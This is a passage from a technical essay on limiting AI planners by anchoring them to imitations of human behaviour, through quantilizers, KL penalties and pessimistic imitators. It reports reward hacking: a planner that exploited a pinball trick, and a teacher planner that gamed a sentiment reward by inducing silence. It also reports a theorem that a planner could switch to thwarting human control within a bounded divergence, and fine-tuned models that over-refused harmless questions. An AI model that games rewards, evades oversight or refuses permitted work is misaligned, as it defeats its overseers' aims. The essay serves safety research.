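The designer does not need to know what the harm is. If one in 100,000 of the plans that human traders would try causes a crash, then at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's plans does, even if nobody thought to include crashes in the score. This is an advantage in the open world, where designers can't list everything that might go wrong but may be able to say that people doing a certain job seldom cause a catastrophe.

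MIRI also considers the worry that a system with modest aims might meet them by building a second system that maximizes. A quantilizer would seldom do this as long as people seldom do it, because building a maximizer would then have a low probability under the trusted distribution.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem. Suppose a strategy makes some action fifty times as likely as people do. Since we don't know how harmful each action is, all the harm that people cause might come from that one action, and then the strategy would cause fifty times as much. The guarantee therefore depends only on the largest ratio between the strategy's probability of taking an action and people's. If a designer caps this ratio at 1/*q*, the strategy gets the most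 utility by raising the best actions to the cap and dropping the others, as a quantilizer does.

A strategy with any chance of taking an action that people never take has no guarantee. Carey points out that this includes some planners that look anchored. For example, a planner might score each action by a weighted sum of reward and humanlikeness and take the top one. If the possible actions form a continuum, any single action has zero probability under the trusted distribution, so the possible loss is unlimited. The solution to the anchored objective avoids this, but only if the planner samples from it, and a planner that always plays the most probable action loses the guarantee.

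### When imitation has the better guarantee

The cost bound does not always make a quantilizer preferable to an imitator. Carey divides true utility into the explicit score and a hidden part that the designer left out, and assumes that human actions lose at most *k* on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part can only lower true utility, a quantilizer's average true utility is at least its average explicit score minus *k*/*q*, and an imitator's is at least its average explicit score minus *k*.

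Suppose *k* is 1 and people's actions score 10 on average, with 13 for the best half and 15 for the best tenth. Imitation then guarantees 10 − 1 = 9, quantilizing at 0.5 guarantees 13 − 2 = 11, and quantilizing at 0.1 guarantees only 15 − 10 = 5. Lowering *q* raises the guarantee only while the score rises by more than the possible harm, which doubles each time *q* halves.

The guarantee for quantilizers also depends on the assumption that the hidden part does only harm, although a fixed limit on hidden benefits is enough to give a similar result. If human actions have large hidden benefits and harms that roughly cancel, a quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. Carey proves that in this case only plain imitation has any guarantee. If instead there is a limit on how bad the hidden part can be, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization,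 never from a quantilizer in between. An agent managing a company or a research program could do great unmeasured good or harm, so it is far from clear that it meets the condition under which quantilizing is best.

Carey also ran three small experiments in which the score was flawed, unlike in the board games. In the first, a car in a valley earned reward for being far to the right, but the real aim was to reach the finish line quickly. In the second, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the real aim was to travel without falling. The third was a video pinball game in which players can pile up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the designer wanted to rule out.

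Planners that maximized the flawed score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those planners on the real aim. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theory gave any guarantee for the quantilizer. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilizers, and the pinball network had just 380 recorded games to learn from.

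MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming that costs are independent. Both versions take the trusted distribution as given. A quantilizer built on an imitation network multiplies the network's probabilities by up to 1/*q*, including any that are already too high.

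### What a KL budget guarantees

Language-model training limits the KL divergence, which is an average, while Taylor's bound limits the largest ratio. A KL budget gives a guarantee as well, but a much looser one. If the anchor gives a disaster probability ε, then the smallest divergence at which a planner can raise it to *p* is

*p* · ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) · ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε))

The planner reaches this minimum by making the disaster more likely and otherwise behaving exactly like the anchor. With a disaster that has a probability of one in a million under the anchor, the formula gives these limits:

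| KL budget, nats | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

One nat is far less than the 10 and 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues allowed per conversation, but it is enough to raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to close to one in ten.

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the trusted distribution, and it can raise the probability of the disaster to at most one in 100,000. A planner that only has to keep its KL divergence below 2.3 nats can raise that probability to 20%. This is because the planner can concentrate all of its divergence on one action, while the quantilizer has to spread it over the whole top tenth of the distribution. A KL limit would have to be about 0.000014 nats to protect against this disaster as well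 as the quantilizer does.

These limits describe the worst case, which arises only if the disaster scores very well. The ordinary penalty gives a better guarantee if the estimated values of all actions lie within a range *D*. The policy that solves the anchored objective then never makes an action more than exp(*D*/λ) times as likely as the anchor does. If λ is half of *D*, the factor is 7.4, so this strongly anchored planner is at least as safe as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.14. If λ is a tenth of *D*, the factor is about 22,000, and the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster can reach 2%.

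So the guarantee is real, but it needs either a very small budget or a very strong anchor. In Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, a factor of ten would require a λ of about 0.43. That is more than four times the strength at which the anchored search played only moderately better than an imitator. It is also several thousand times the strength Diplodocus used for most of its own orders.

### Anchored drivers

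The mathematics doesn't show whether anchoring is useful outside games. Driving is a fair test because drivers coordinate through habits that nobody has fully written down. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated drivers much as the Diplomacy agents were trained. They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then had copies of a driving policy practice together in 200 short traffic scenes, with a small penalty for departing from that network.

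A car earned 1 point for getting within two meters of its destination and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The reward had no term for following traffic rules or keeping a safe distance from other cars, because Cornelisse and Vinitsky wanted those habits to come from the anchor.

They tested the drivers on 10,000 new scenes. In some tests the same policy drove every car, and in others it drove one car while the rest repeated the recorded movements of human drivers.

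| Driver | Reached goal, own copies | Collided, own copies | Reached goal, recorded humans | Collided, recorded humans | Left road, recorded humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play, no anchor | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The anchored and unanchored drivers did almost equally well among copies of themselves, but among recorded humans the unanchored driver's collision rate tripled while the anchored driver's roughly doubled. The difference was larger where paths crossed. In the training scenes, unanchored drivers whose route intersected at least one other collided 40% to 65% of the time, while the anchored drivers' rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher than among copies. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and saw the anchored cars keeping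 more distance from others and matching the recordings better. The anchored cars also stayed much closer to the paths that people had driven, deviating by an average of 0.54, compared with 1.32 for the unanchored cars.

This driving result is perhaps the best evidence that the game results generalize. The reward curves looked alike with and without the anchor, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen little difference between two quite different ways of driving. The anchor added habits that the reward had left out, even though the anchor on its own reached its goal less than half the time in new scenes.

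The result has limits as a test of safety. On new scenes, the anchored driver reached the goal and stayed on the road more often than the imitator, but it collided with recorded humans about as often. It also left the road more often than the unanchored driver. Cornelisse and Vinitsky report that the off-road rate rose as they strengthened the anchor, because the anchor passed on the imitation network's flaws. The recorded cars could not react, so a real driver would have braked to avoid some of the collisions. The penalty was also KL(τ‖π), the less protective order, as in chess and Go.

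Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that, unlike the games researchers, they had no access to the true reward. They say it is unclear whether the penalty can make up for missing reward terms.

### Agreement among answers

Researchers have also applied the algorithm behind the Diplomacy agents to language. *Regularized Conventions* (2023) uses it to model pragmatic reasoning, the way people read more into a remark than its literal meaning. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a practical problem with language models, which can answer a question and then reject the same answer when asked whether it is correct.

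The two ways of asking become two players. A coin flip decides whether the first player, the generator, must pick a correct or an incorrect answer from a list. The second player, the discriminator, sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator had. Both earn a point if the guess is right.

On its own, this game rewards the players for agreeing, whether or not they are right. Asked where Barack Obama was born, they could agree that "Nairobi" is correct and "Honolulu" is incorrect, and score as well as players who agreed on the true answer. Jacob, Shen and colleagues therefore penalize each player for straying from the language model's original probabilities. They set λ to 0.1 for both players and run the algorithm for 5,000 rounds, without changing the model. On several question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model used this way outperformed models with 65 billion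 and 540 billion parameters.

The anchor here is the model's own initial probabilities, not a separate record of human behavior, and the players choose from a fixed list of candidates. If the model initially gave Nairobi a very high probability, the penalty would pull both players toward Nairobi. Still, in the experiment the same formula improved a language model without any retraining. The anchor's contribution is also clear, because the reward alone could not distinguish a true answer from a false one.

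In both of these trials, the anchor mostly decided between options that the reward did not distinguish. Many styles of driving reach the destination and many conventions produce agreement, and the penalty selected the familiar one. If two actions have equal value, the anchored policy keeps them in exactly the proportions the anchor gives them, however small λ is. A reward that favors the wrong action is a harder problem, because the anchor has to be strong enough to outweigh it. Neither trial gave the planner a large reward for doing something its designers would have hated. Carey's experiments did, and plain imitation was often the better choice there.

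### Drift in language models

Two studies from 2026 directly test whether a language model that already behaves well keeps doing so when developers train it for something else.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) took four small models that could already follow instructions and trained them further on mathematics or programming. They then measured 15 behaviors that this training was not meant to affect, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery of the user and stated willingness to accept shutdown. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked examples, changed these measures by about 5 percentage points on average.

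The fine-tuning was repeated on two 3-billion-parameter models with a KL penalty toward the original model. The average shift fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 3.80 at a strength of 0.1 and 2.29 at 0.5. Of 112 detailed measures, the number that had clearly moved fell from 32 to 13. The weakest penalty, 0.05, made little difference. The penalty was the only intended difference between runs, so this is experimental evidence that an anchor can preserve behavior that nobody is rewarding, although each setting was run only once.

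Whether preserving behavior is good depends on the behavior. Without the penalty, the measures improved about as often as they worsened, and the penalty reduced both the improvements and the declines. The anchor was also a model that developers had already trained to behave well, rather than one trained only to imitate people. Several of the measures that sound most relevant to a powerful planner, such as power-seeking, come from multiple-choice questions about the model's preferences, and its answers may be weak evidence of how it would act.

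Elcock and colleagues also trained all four models with rewards for correct solutions, and the average shift was only 1.5 points, even though the penalty strength was just 0.005. They conclude that reinforcement learning preserves behavior better than fine-tuning does, even with the penalty. All the reinforcement-learning runs used the same weak penalty, so the comparison can't show how much of the stability came from the anchor. Some of it may have come from reinforcement learning itself, which trains a model on text it has just produced and that was therefore already fairly probable.

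Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, studied existing models instead of varying a penalty. They compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the instruction-tuned models they were made from. Developers had converted the models using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with GRPO, or distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output. Kini and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the original and the converted model for three conversions with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives results for neutral prompts, with behavior scores averaged over all the models of each type.

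| Conversion | KL on ethics questions, nats | Ethics accuracy | KL on toxicity prompts, nats | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.1% | – | 17.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 410 | 25.7% | 474 | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 19 | 53.3% | 346 | 31.4% |
| Distillation | 27 | 52.5% | 357 | 20.3% |

The model that drifted furthest is in the group with the sharpest losses, as we would expect if the case for anchoring is right. Much of the fall in ethics accuracy came from refusals. The fine-tuned models refused to answer 83% of these harmless questions, compared with 0.5% for the original models.

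The relation is much less consistent outside that group. On toxicity prompts, distilled models drifted slightly further than GRPO models but were hardly more toxic than the originals, while GRPO models were far more toxic. GRPO models also showed the largest increase in stereotyping, and supervised fine-tuning barely changed stereotyping on neutral prompts. The figures can't show that drift caused the losses, because they cover only three conversions and the penalty wasn't varied in a controlled way. Kini and colleagues call their analysis "diagnostic rather than causal".

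They also measured the drift from a plain text predictor to the instruction-tuned model, a change developers make on purpose. It was between 9 and 23 nats, depending on the prompts. On questions about recent events it was 13 nats, more than either GRPO or distillation added afterward. The size of a divergence alone therefore doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

Those 9 to 23 nats also show the limits of the formal guarantee, since 13.8 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million disaster certain. Most of the divergence presumably goes into harmless things such as tone, format and length, but a cap limits only the total. With the text predictor as the anchor, a cap low enough to rule out rare disasters would also have ruled out the training that made the model a usable assistant.

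## The case that an imitation of people is an unreliable anchor

The guarantees for quantilizers and KL budgets protect against a disaster only if the anchor already gives that disaster a very low probability. But the anchor is a trained network, and its probabilities for rare actions are guesses that depend on its training data.

### Game records and pretraining text

A chess record shows what two people did under one set of rules. A program can reconstruct the position before each move and list every legal move the player passed over. If players on Lichess almost never give away a queen for nothing, the records contain millions of positions where they could have done so and didn't. An anchored chess program then plays from more positions of the same kind, with the same pieces and the same aim.

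A pretrained model, a language model trained only to predict text, learns from what people wrote, which is a poor guide to what they did. Newspapers report frauds but not the accountants who had the same opportunity and ignored it. Novels contain poisoners and machines that turn on their makers. Some text on the web comes from other language models. The model learns one set of probabilities from all this text, so it is hard to say whose behavior it imitates. A designer who wants to rely on a trusted policy *h* would first have to decide which people it should imitate.

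The text has the fewest examples of the situations where a safety anchor matters most. A very capable agent might manage thousands of accounts, run many copies of itself and notice a flaw in the software that scores its work. Hardly anyone has been in that position, and much of what people have written about it is fiction. The model still has to assign a probability to every possible next step, so it extrapolates from people in other positions. Demonstrations by hired contractors, like those used for InstructGPT, are closer to a game record because we know who produced them and what the task was, but they only cover work that a contractor can do.

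Imitation networks make mistakes in games too, as the Hanabi network did, but those mistakes lose points, and researchers can find them by playing more games.

### Near the imitator, far from the people

Cohen and colleagues analyzed how an imitator's guesses affect a planner anchored to it. In their setting, trusted people take the first actions, an imitator learns from them, and a planner then acts under a limit on how far it can diverge from the imitator. To count as trusted, the people only have to avoid the particular outcomes that the designer fears.

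Imitation learning makes KL(*h*‖τ) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π‖τ) small. The designer wants KL(π‖*h*) to be small, and this does not follow.

Suppose there are two actions, one safe and one harmful, and people always take the safe one. After training, the anchor still gives the harmful action a probability of 0.5%. KL(*h*‖τ) is then −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, which looks like excellent imitation. A planner that copies the anchor exactly has zero divergence from it, but takes the harmful action once in 200 steps on average. Because people never take that action, KL(π‖*h*) is infinite, and it would be infinite for any nonzero probability the anchor gave the harmful action.

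The infinite figure overstates the problem because it depends on people *never* taking the action. If they took it once in a million times, KL(π‖*h*) would be only 0.04 nats. But a planner that copied the anchor would still take the action 5,000 times as often as people do, and one that gains from the action has reason to take it even more often. Making the action certain requires a KL divergence of 5.3 nats from this anchor, compared with 13.8 nats from a perfect model of the people.

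### What a careful predictor cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that the problem remains even with an ideal imitator. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. As data arrive, hypotheses that predicted them well gain weight and the others lose it. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

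The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose an event *E* that has not yet happened, such as the agent being about to send its first email to the White House.
2. Take any hypothesis about how people act. Write a second one that makes the same predictions until *E* happens and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
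4. All the data so far came before *E*, so both hypotheses have made identical predictions, and the data have not changed the ratio of their weights.
5. When *E* happens, the hypotheses that now predict reward-seeking together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
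6. A planner that follows this policy from then on has a total divergence from the imitator of at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

(The theorem as printed in the 2024 preprint divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. That gives a looser limit, which is still true.)

Δ is the length of the code that describes the event, the reward, and a search for high-reward policies, together with a number that sets when the search stops. The code does not have to list the actions the search finds, because "do whatever earns the most reward" is short to state even if carrying it out takes great ingenuity.

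If Δ is 30 bits, the imitator gives the switch to reward-seeking a probability of at least about one in a billion, so the switch adds at most 21 nats to the planner's divergence from the imitator. Most of that divergence comes at the start, because once the planner has taken a few reward-seeking actions, the imitator gives much more weight to the hypotheses that predicted them, and further such actions add very little. The 21-nat limit therefore holds for the rest of the agent's life, however long that is. The planner can also avoid adding any divergence by behaving exactly like the imitator until a suitable event comes along.

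Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get near-maximal reward only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward. The theorem would apply even if the people in the data would never do this under any circumstances.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of the code small, since it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But in an ordinary programming language, even a short program like this would probably take thousands of bits. At 1,000 bits the theorem's upper limit is 693 nats, far above a budget of 10 or 20 nats. The true figure may be lower, but the theorem alone does not show that a tight budget for the agent's whole life would fail. The theorem is a stronger objection to a penalty or allowance per step, since the total can reach that much over a long task.

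### Why more data barely helps

Showing the imitator more of what people do does not by itself justify a looser budget, because the amount of data does not appear in the limit. More data helps only when it includes simple events that had not happened before, which leaves the planner with unprecedented events that take longer to describe.

This effect is extremely weak. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. Their proof uses simple events, such as reaching a particular time step. However much time has passed, some later step has a short description. After a million steps, for example, step "ten million" is still to come.

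The result sets no limit on how long the planner must wait for the next very simple event, which could come after any real deployment has ended. But other new events happen all the time in the open world. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but keep encountering new road conditions.

Cohen and colleagues also considered whether the KL divergence is the wrong measure, and found that total variation distance does much worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a cap of 0.1, a planner can move ten percentage points of probability to whatever action it rates highest, whether people take that action every day or never. They prove that only actions that maximize estimated reward become more likely under such a cap.

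Some alternatives to a KL budget would let a planner take an action a tenth of the time even if a perfect model of people ruled it out. A KL budget excludes such an action, so Cohen and colleagues keep the KL divergence and look for a better imitator.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model they call nearly state of the art. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the planner wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral also served as the planner's anchor. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the planner received that rating as its reward. A designer might expect this reward to produce an encouraging teacher.

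The planner learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Empty turns also use very few tokens, so the planner could fit many of them into a 256-token conversation and collect the reward each time. With a budget of 20 nats, it made both sides fall silent and switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or make sure that the student stayed silent, but the planner still used almost all of it trying to produce silence, with moderate success.

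Most of the penalty for departing from the anchor, Mixtral, came from the first few replies. Mixtral continues patterns, so once a transcript contains several blank turns, silence is what the anchor itself predicts. This would seldom appear in conversations sampled from Mixtral alone, without a planner steering toward it.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps meeting remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, the rate that matches a budget of 10 nats. They base that doubt on judgment rather than a count. If they are right, the planner stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was more than 10 nats from the people it imitates. Blank turns might also be fairly common in badly formatted web transcripts. Mixtral would then be imitating its data accurately, and the mistake would be treating that data as a record of how teachers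 behave.

For each pair of conversations, GPT-3.5 chose which teacher was better and which was more complex and unpredictable. The table shows how often the first-named teacher won, with 95% margins of error.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat planner against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat planner against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
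| 20-nat planner against 10-nat planner | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Cohen and colleagues then trained the planners further on conversations of 512 tokens, with the same total divergence budgets. Although this halved the divergence available per token, the teacher's share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20 nats. Switching to silence uses the same amount of divergence in a long conversation as in a short one, and more of the long conversation comes after the switch. The average divergence per token is therefore a poor guide to how strange the behavior is.

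The experiment was small, with three training runs at each budget after Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run in which the planner had not learned to earn much reward. The result was bad teaching, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the distance between the experiment and the theorem. Solomonoff induction is an ideal that no computer can fully carry out. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian predictor, although its training objective is the one a Bayesian would choose. The experiment also didn't test the premise that policies earning nearly the maximum reward are simple *because* they maximize it, since silence is simple whatever the reward is. The experiment therefore shows that a planner can easily push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would probably avoid, but not that it could as easily push one into an elaborate plan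 to seize control. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they still describe current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy they propose uses an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022. It differs from an ordinary Bayesian imitator in how it handles disagreement among its hypotheses:

1. Rank the hypotheses by their current weight.
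2. Keep a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a number that the designer chooses.
3. Give each action the *lowest* probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. Use what is left over as the probability of asking a person what to do.

The invented Diplomacy turn shows the difference. Suppose the imitator has three hypotheses about how people play it, and α is 0.2.

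| | Weight | Hold | Support | Convoy | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.6 | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.3 | 50% | 45% | 5% | – |
| Hypothesis C | 0.1 | 20% | 20% | 60% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | – | 53% | 39.5% | 7.5% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |

The pessimistic imitator drops hypothesis C because its weight of 0.1 is less than 0.2 times the total. Of the two remaining hypotheses, A assigns the convoy zero probability, so the imitator does too. The ordinary imitator assigns it 7.5%, mostly from C, the least likely hypothesis, and a planner can increase that probability.

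The guarantee assumes that one of the hypotheses describes the people exactly. If α is less than δ times that hypothesis's starting weight, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most δ. As long as the true hypothesis stays, the lowest probability that the remaining hypotheses give an action is at most the probability that people give it. So KL(π‖τ) is at least KL(π‖*h*), and any planner within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people. This closes the gap in the example with the safe and harmful actions, because no planner with a finite budget can take an action that people never take.

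The imitator also handles unprecedented events differently. If its set of hypotheses includes some that predict reward-seeking after the event and others that predict ordinary behavior, few actions get much probability from all of them, and the imitator asks for help. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The planner also has to be able to ask for help. If the hypotheses disagree completely, every action has zero probability and no choice fits within the budget. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the planner decline to act and scoring an unfinished task as zero, so that it still has a reason to act when it can.

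When the imitator acts alone, its probability of asking falls toward zero over time, fast enough that the cubes of the probabilities at each step add up to a finite total over an infinite lifetime. A probability of 1/√t at step *t* would satisfy this condition and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. A planner that looks for unusual ways to earn reward might encounter disagreement more often than that.

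Choosing α is also difficult. If describing how people behave takes a million bits, the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), and α has to be even smaller. The imitator would then keep an immense number of hypotheses, and it might ask about nearly everything until it had seen a great deal of data.

The largest obstacle is that nobody can compute this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. They mention replacing the full set of hypotheses with an ensemble of several separately trained models. They are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important hypothesis. They also concede that any anchor of this sort could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

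### Imitators that are too sure of themselves

An ideal Bayesian imitator spreads its probability widely in unfamiliar situations, which leaves the penalty weak. Real networks can have the opposite fault and spread it too narrowly. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* studied simulated robots, whose imitation networks predict an average action and a spread around it. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the spread shrank to almost nothing when it should have grown to reflect the lack of data. This happened because training only fits the network to the demonstrations and does nothing to keep it uncertain elsewhere.

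This makes the penalty far too strong. If the planner and the anchor have the same spread σ and their average actions differ by *m*, the divergence between them is *m*²/(2σ²). With *m* = 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 50 nats when σ is 0.01. The planner then has to follow the anchor closely in the situations where the anchor is least accurate.

Several common fixes did not work. Rewarding randomness while training the imitator did not prevent the collapse, nor did penalizing large network weights. An ensemble of networks did not fully prevent it. Setting a minimum spread kept the divergence finite, but the penalty still pulled the planner toward bad guesses.

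A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the recorded examples, did work as an anchor. In one test, a simulated hand had to open a door. Every anchor had the same average action, which succeeded about 80% of the time on its own, but they differed in how widely they spread actions around that average. The planner trained with the Gaussian process's spread opened the door almost every time. With spreads from neural networks, including ensembles, its success rate never rose above about 20% and eventually fell.

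The remedy suits the goal of these experiments, learning a task quickly, because the anchor guides the planner near the demonstrations and lets it explore freely elsewhere. For safety, though, an anchor that stops constraining the planner in unfamiliar situations is the failure that Cohen and colleagues describe. Their pessimistic imitator gives the planner less freedom in those situations and calls in a person. So a designer who fixes an overconfident anchor in the way that is best for learning could make it worse at restraining the planner.

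The robot results are also evidence against using an ensemble as a substitute for the pessimistic imitator. In that imitator, only disagreement among its hypotheses triggers a request for help. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same high-confidence prediction in an unfamiliar situation, the planner gets no warning. The results come from small networks that controlled robots, and an ensemble of large language models might behave differently.

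### Attempts at a workable version

Work from 2025 onward keeps parts of the pessimistic approach and drops others. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the caution into the reward model rather than the anchor. A KL penalty made the trained policy much better when the reward model was ordinary, but worse when it was pessimistic.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks for help but is not anchored to human behavior. The agent starts with no knowledge of a world where some mistakes are permanent. If one unexplored action leads to lasting success and another to lasting ruin, it cannot safely find out which is which by trying them. So it asks a mentor when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and reuses what it learned when the situation is similar. Plaut and colleagues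 prove that the agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero over time.

The proof depends on having a measure of how similar two situations are, and on what the agent has learned carrying over reliably between similar ones. For a robot, the measure could be based on position and speed, but measuring how similar two requests to a language-model agent are is much harder.

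The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the limit on total loss grows with the number of steps raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the limit after a million steps is about 3% of the maximum possible loss when *n* is 1, and more than half when *n* is 10. The actual loss could be much lower, but the theorem guarantees little for an agent in a complicated world.

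*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that is closer to the pessimistic imitator and works with existing language models. A designer takes several models and assumes that *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The program picks a model at random and has it write an answer. The chance that the program accepts this answer is the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities. If the program rejects the answer, it tries again, and after *R* failed attempts it declines to respond.

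Suppose *s* is 3 and two of five models always write the same harmful answer, while the other three would each write it once in a million times. The program draws the harmful answer in about 40% of attempts but accepts it only about 2.5 times in a million, so each attempt has about a one in a million chance of producing it. With ten attempts allowed, the chance is at most one in 100,000. In general, the risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models, whatever the other models do, and nobody has to define what counts as harmful or recognize it in an answer.

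With *s* = 1, the program uses the lowest probability that any model gives, just as the pessimistic imitator uses the lowest among its hypotheses. But the guarantee covers one response at a time, and Kalai and colleagues warn that risk can build up over repeated use. An agent that takes thousands of steps would need a much stronger guarantee for each step.

The method also needs the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same answers. Earlier experiments found that even harmless models may overlap very little, since there are many ways to word a good answer. Cui, Fu and colleagues found in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that consensus sampling avoids unsafe output by often declining to answer, which makes it less useful, and that it is highly vulnerable when someone deliberately manipulates the unsafe models.

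Agreement among the models is weaker evidence if they learned from much the same text. In a situation that the text hardly covers, they could all overestimate the probability of the same action, and even the lowest estimate would be too high. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no protection when every model is unsafe. To serve as an anchor, an ensemble would need at least one model that gives the action a low enough probability, and the designer would have to show this for situations where nobody has recorded what people do.

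## The case for a looser anchor and the cost to superhuman performance

People would use a superhuman planner mostly for things they don't manage themselves, such as finding a proof that mathematicians have missed. An anchor to human behavior penalizes such things because people don't do them. It penalizes a brilliant plan as heavily as a terrible one if people are equally unlikely to choose either.

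A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* argues that quantilizers are fine for stacking blocks, where a result somewhat better than usual is enough, but not for curing cancer. On this view, curing cancer means doing something unlikely, and a designer can't ask for that while restricting the system to likely actions.

### The price of an improbable plan

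If the anchor gives an outcome probability *p*, a planner that makes the outcome certain uses at least ln(1/*p*) nats of its KL budget, or 4.6 nats for a 1% choice. A plan that needs forty such choices in a row uses about 184 nats, and the anchor would follow it once in 10^80 tries. The larger of the two budgets that Cohen and colleagues tried, 20 nats, is enough for four of the forty choices.

The individual choices don't have to look strange. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of human actions at each of forty decisions also diverges by 184 nats. The same LessWrong contributor points out that a chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is not a 99th-percentile plan and soon leads to situations the human data don't cover.

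The penalty is smaller when many routes lead to the same outcome, because it depends on the total probability of reaching that outcome by any route. If ten different 1% choices would work equally well at each of the forty steps, the penalty is 92 nats. The penalty is also smaller if the planner doesn't always have to succeed. Following the original plan half the time gives a penalty of about 91 nats.

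The penalty for diverging from human behavior depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, a divergence of 184 nats subtracts 18.4 units of reward, so no planner would accept it to gain 1 unit. At λ = 0.0001, the value Diplodocus used for most of its own orders, the same divergence subtracts 0.018.

### How much reward a budget can buy

There is also a limit on how much a planner can gain from a given divergence. It applies when the reward has light tails under the anchor, which means that very high scores are no more common than on a bell curve with some standard deviation σ. The limit follows from the anchored objective:

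1. No policy can score higher on the anchored objective than λ · ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(*r*/λ) over the anchor's actions and *r* is the reward.
2. Measure rewards from the anchor's average. Then a planner's gain over the anchor is at most λ · KL + λ · ln Z.
3. With light tails, ln Z is at most σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is at most λ · KL + σ²/(2λ).
4. This holds for every positive λ. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = σ/√(2 · KL), which gives

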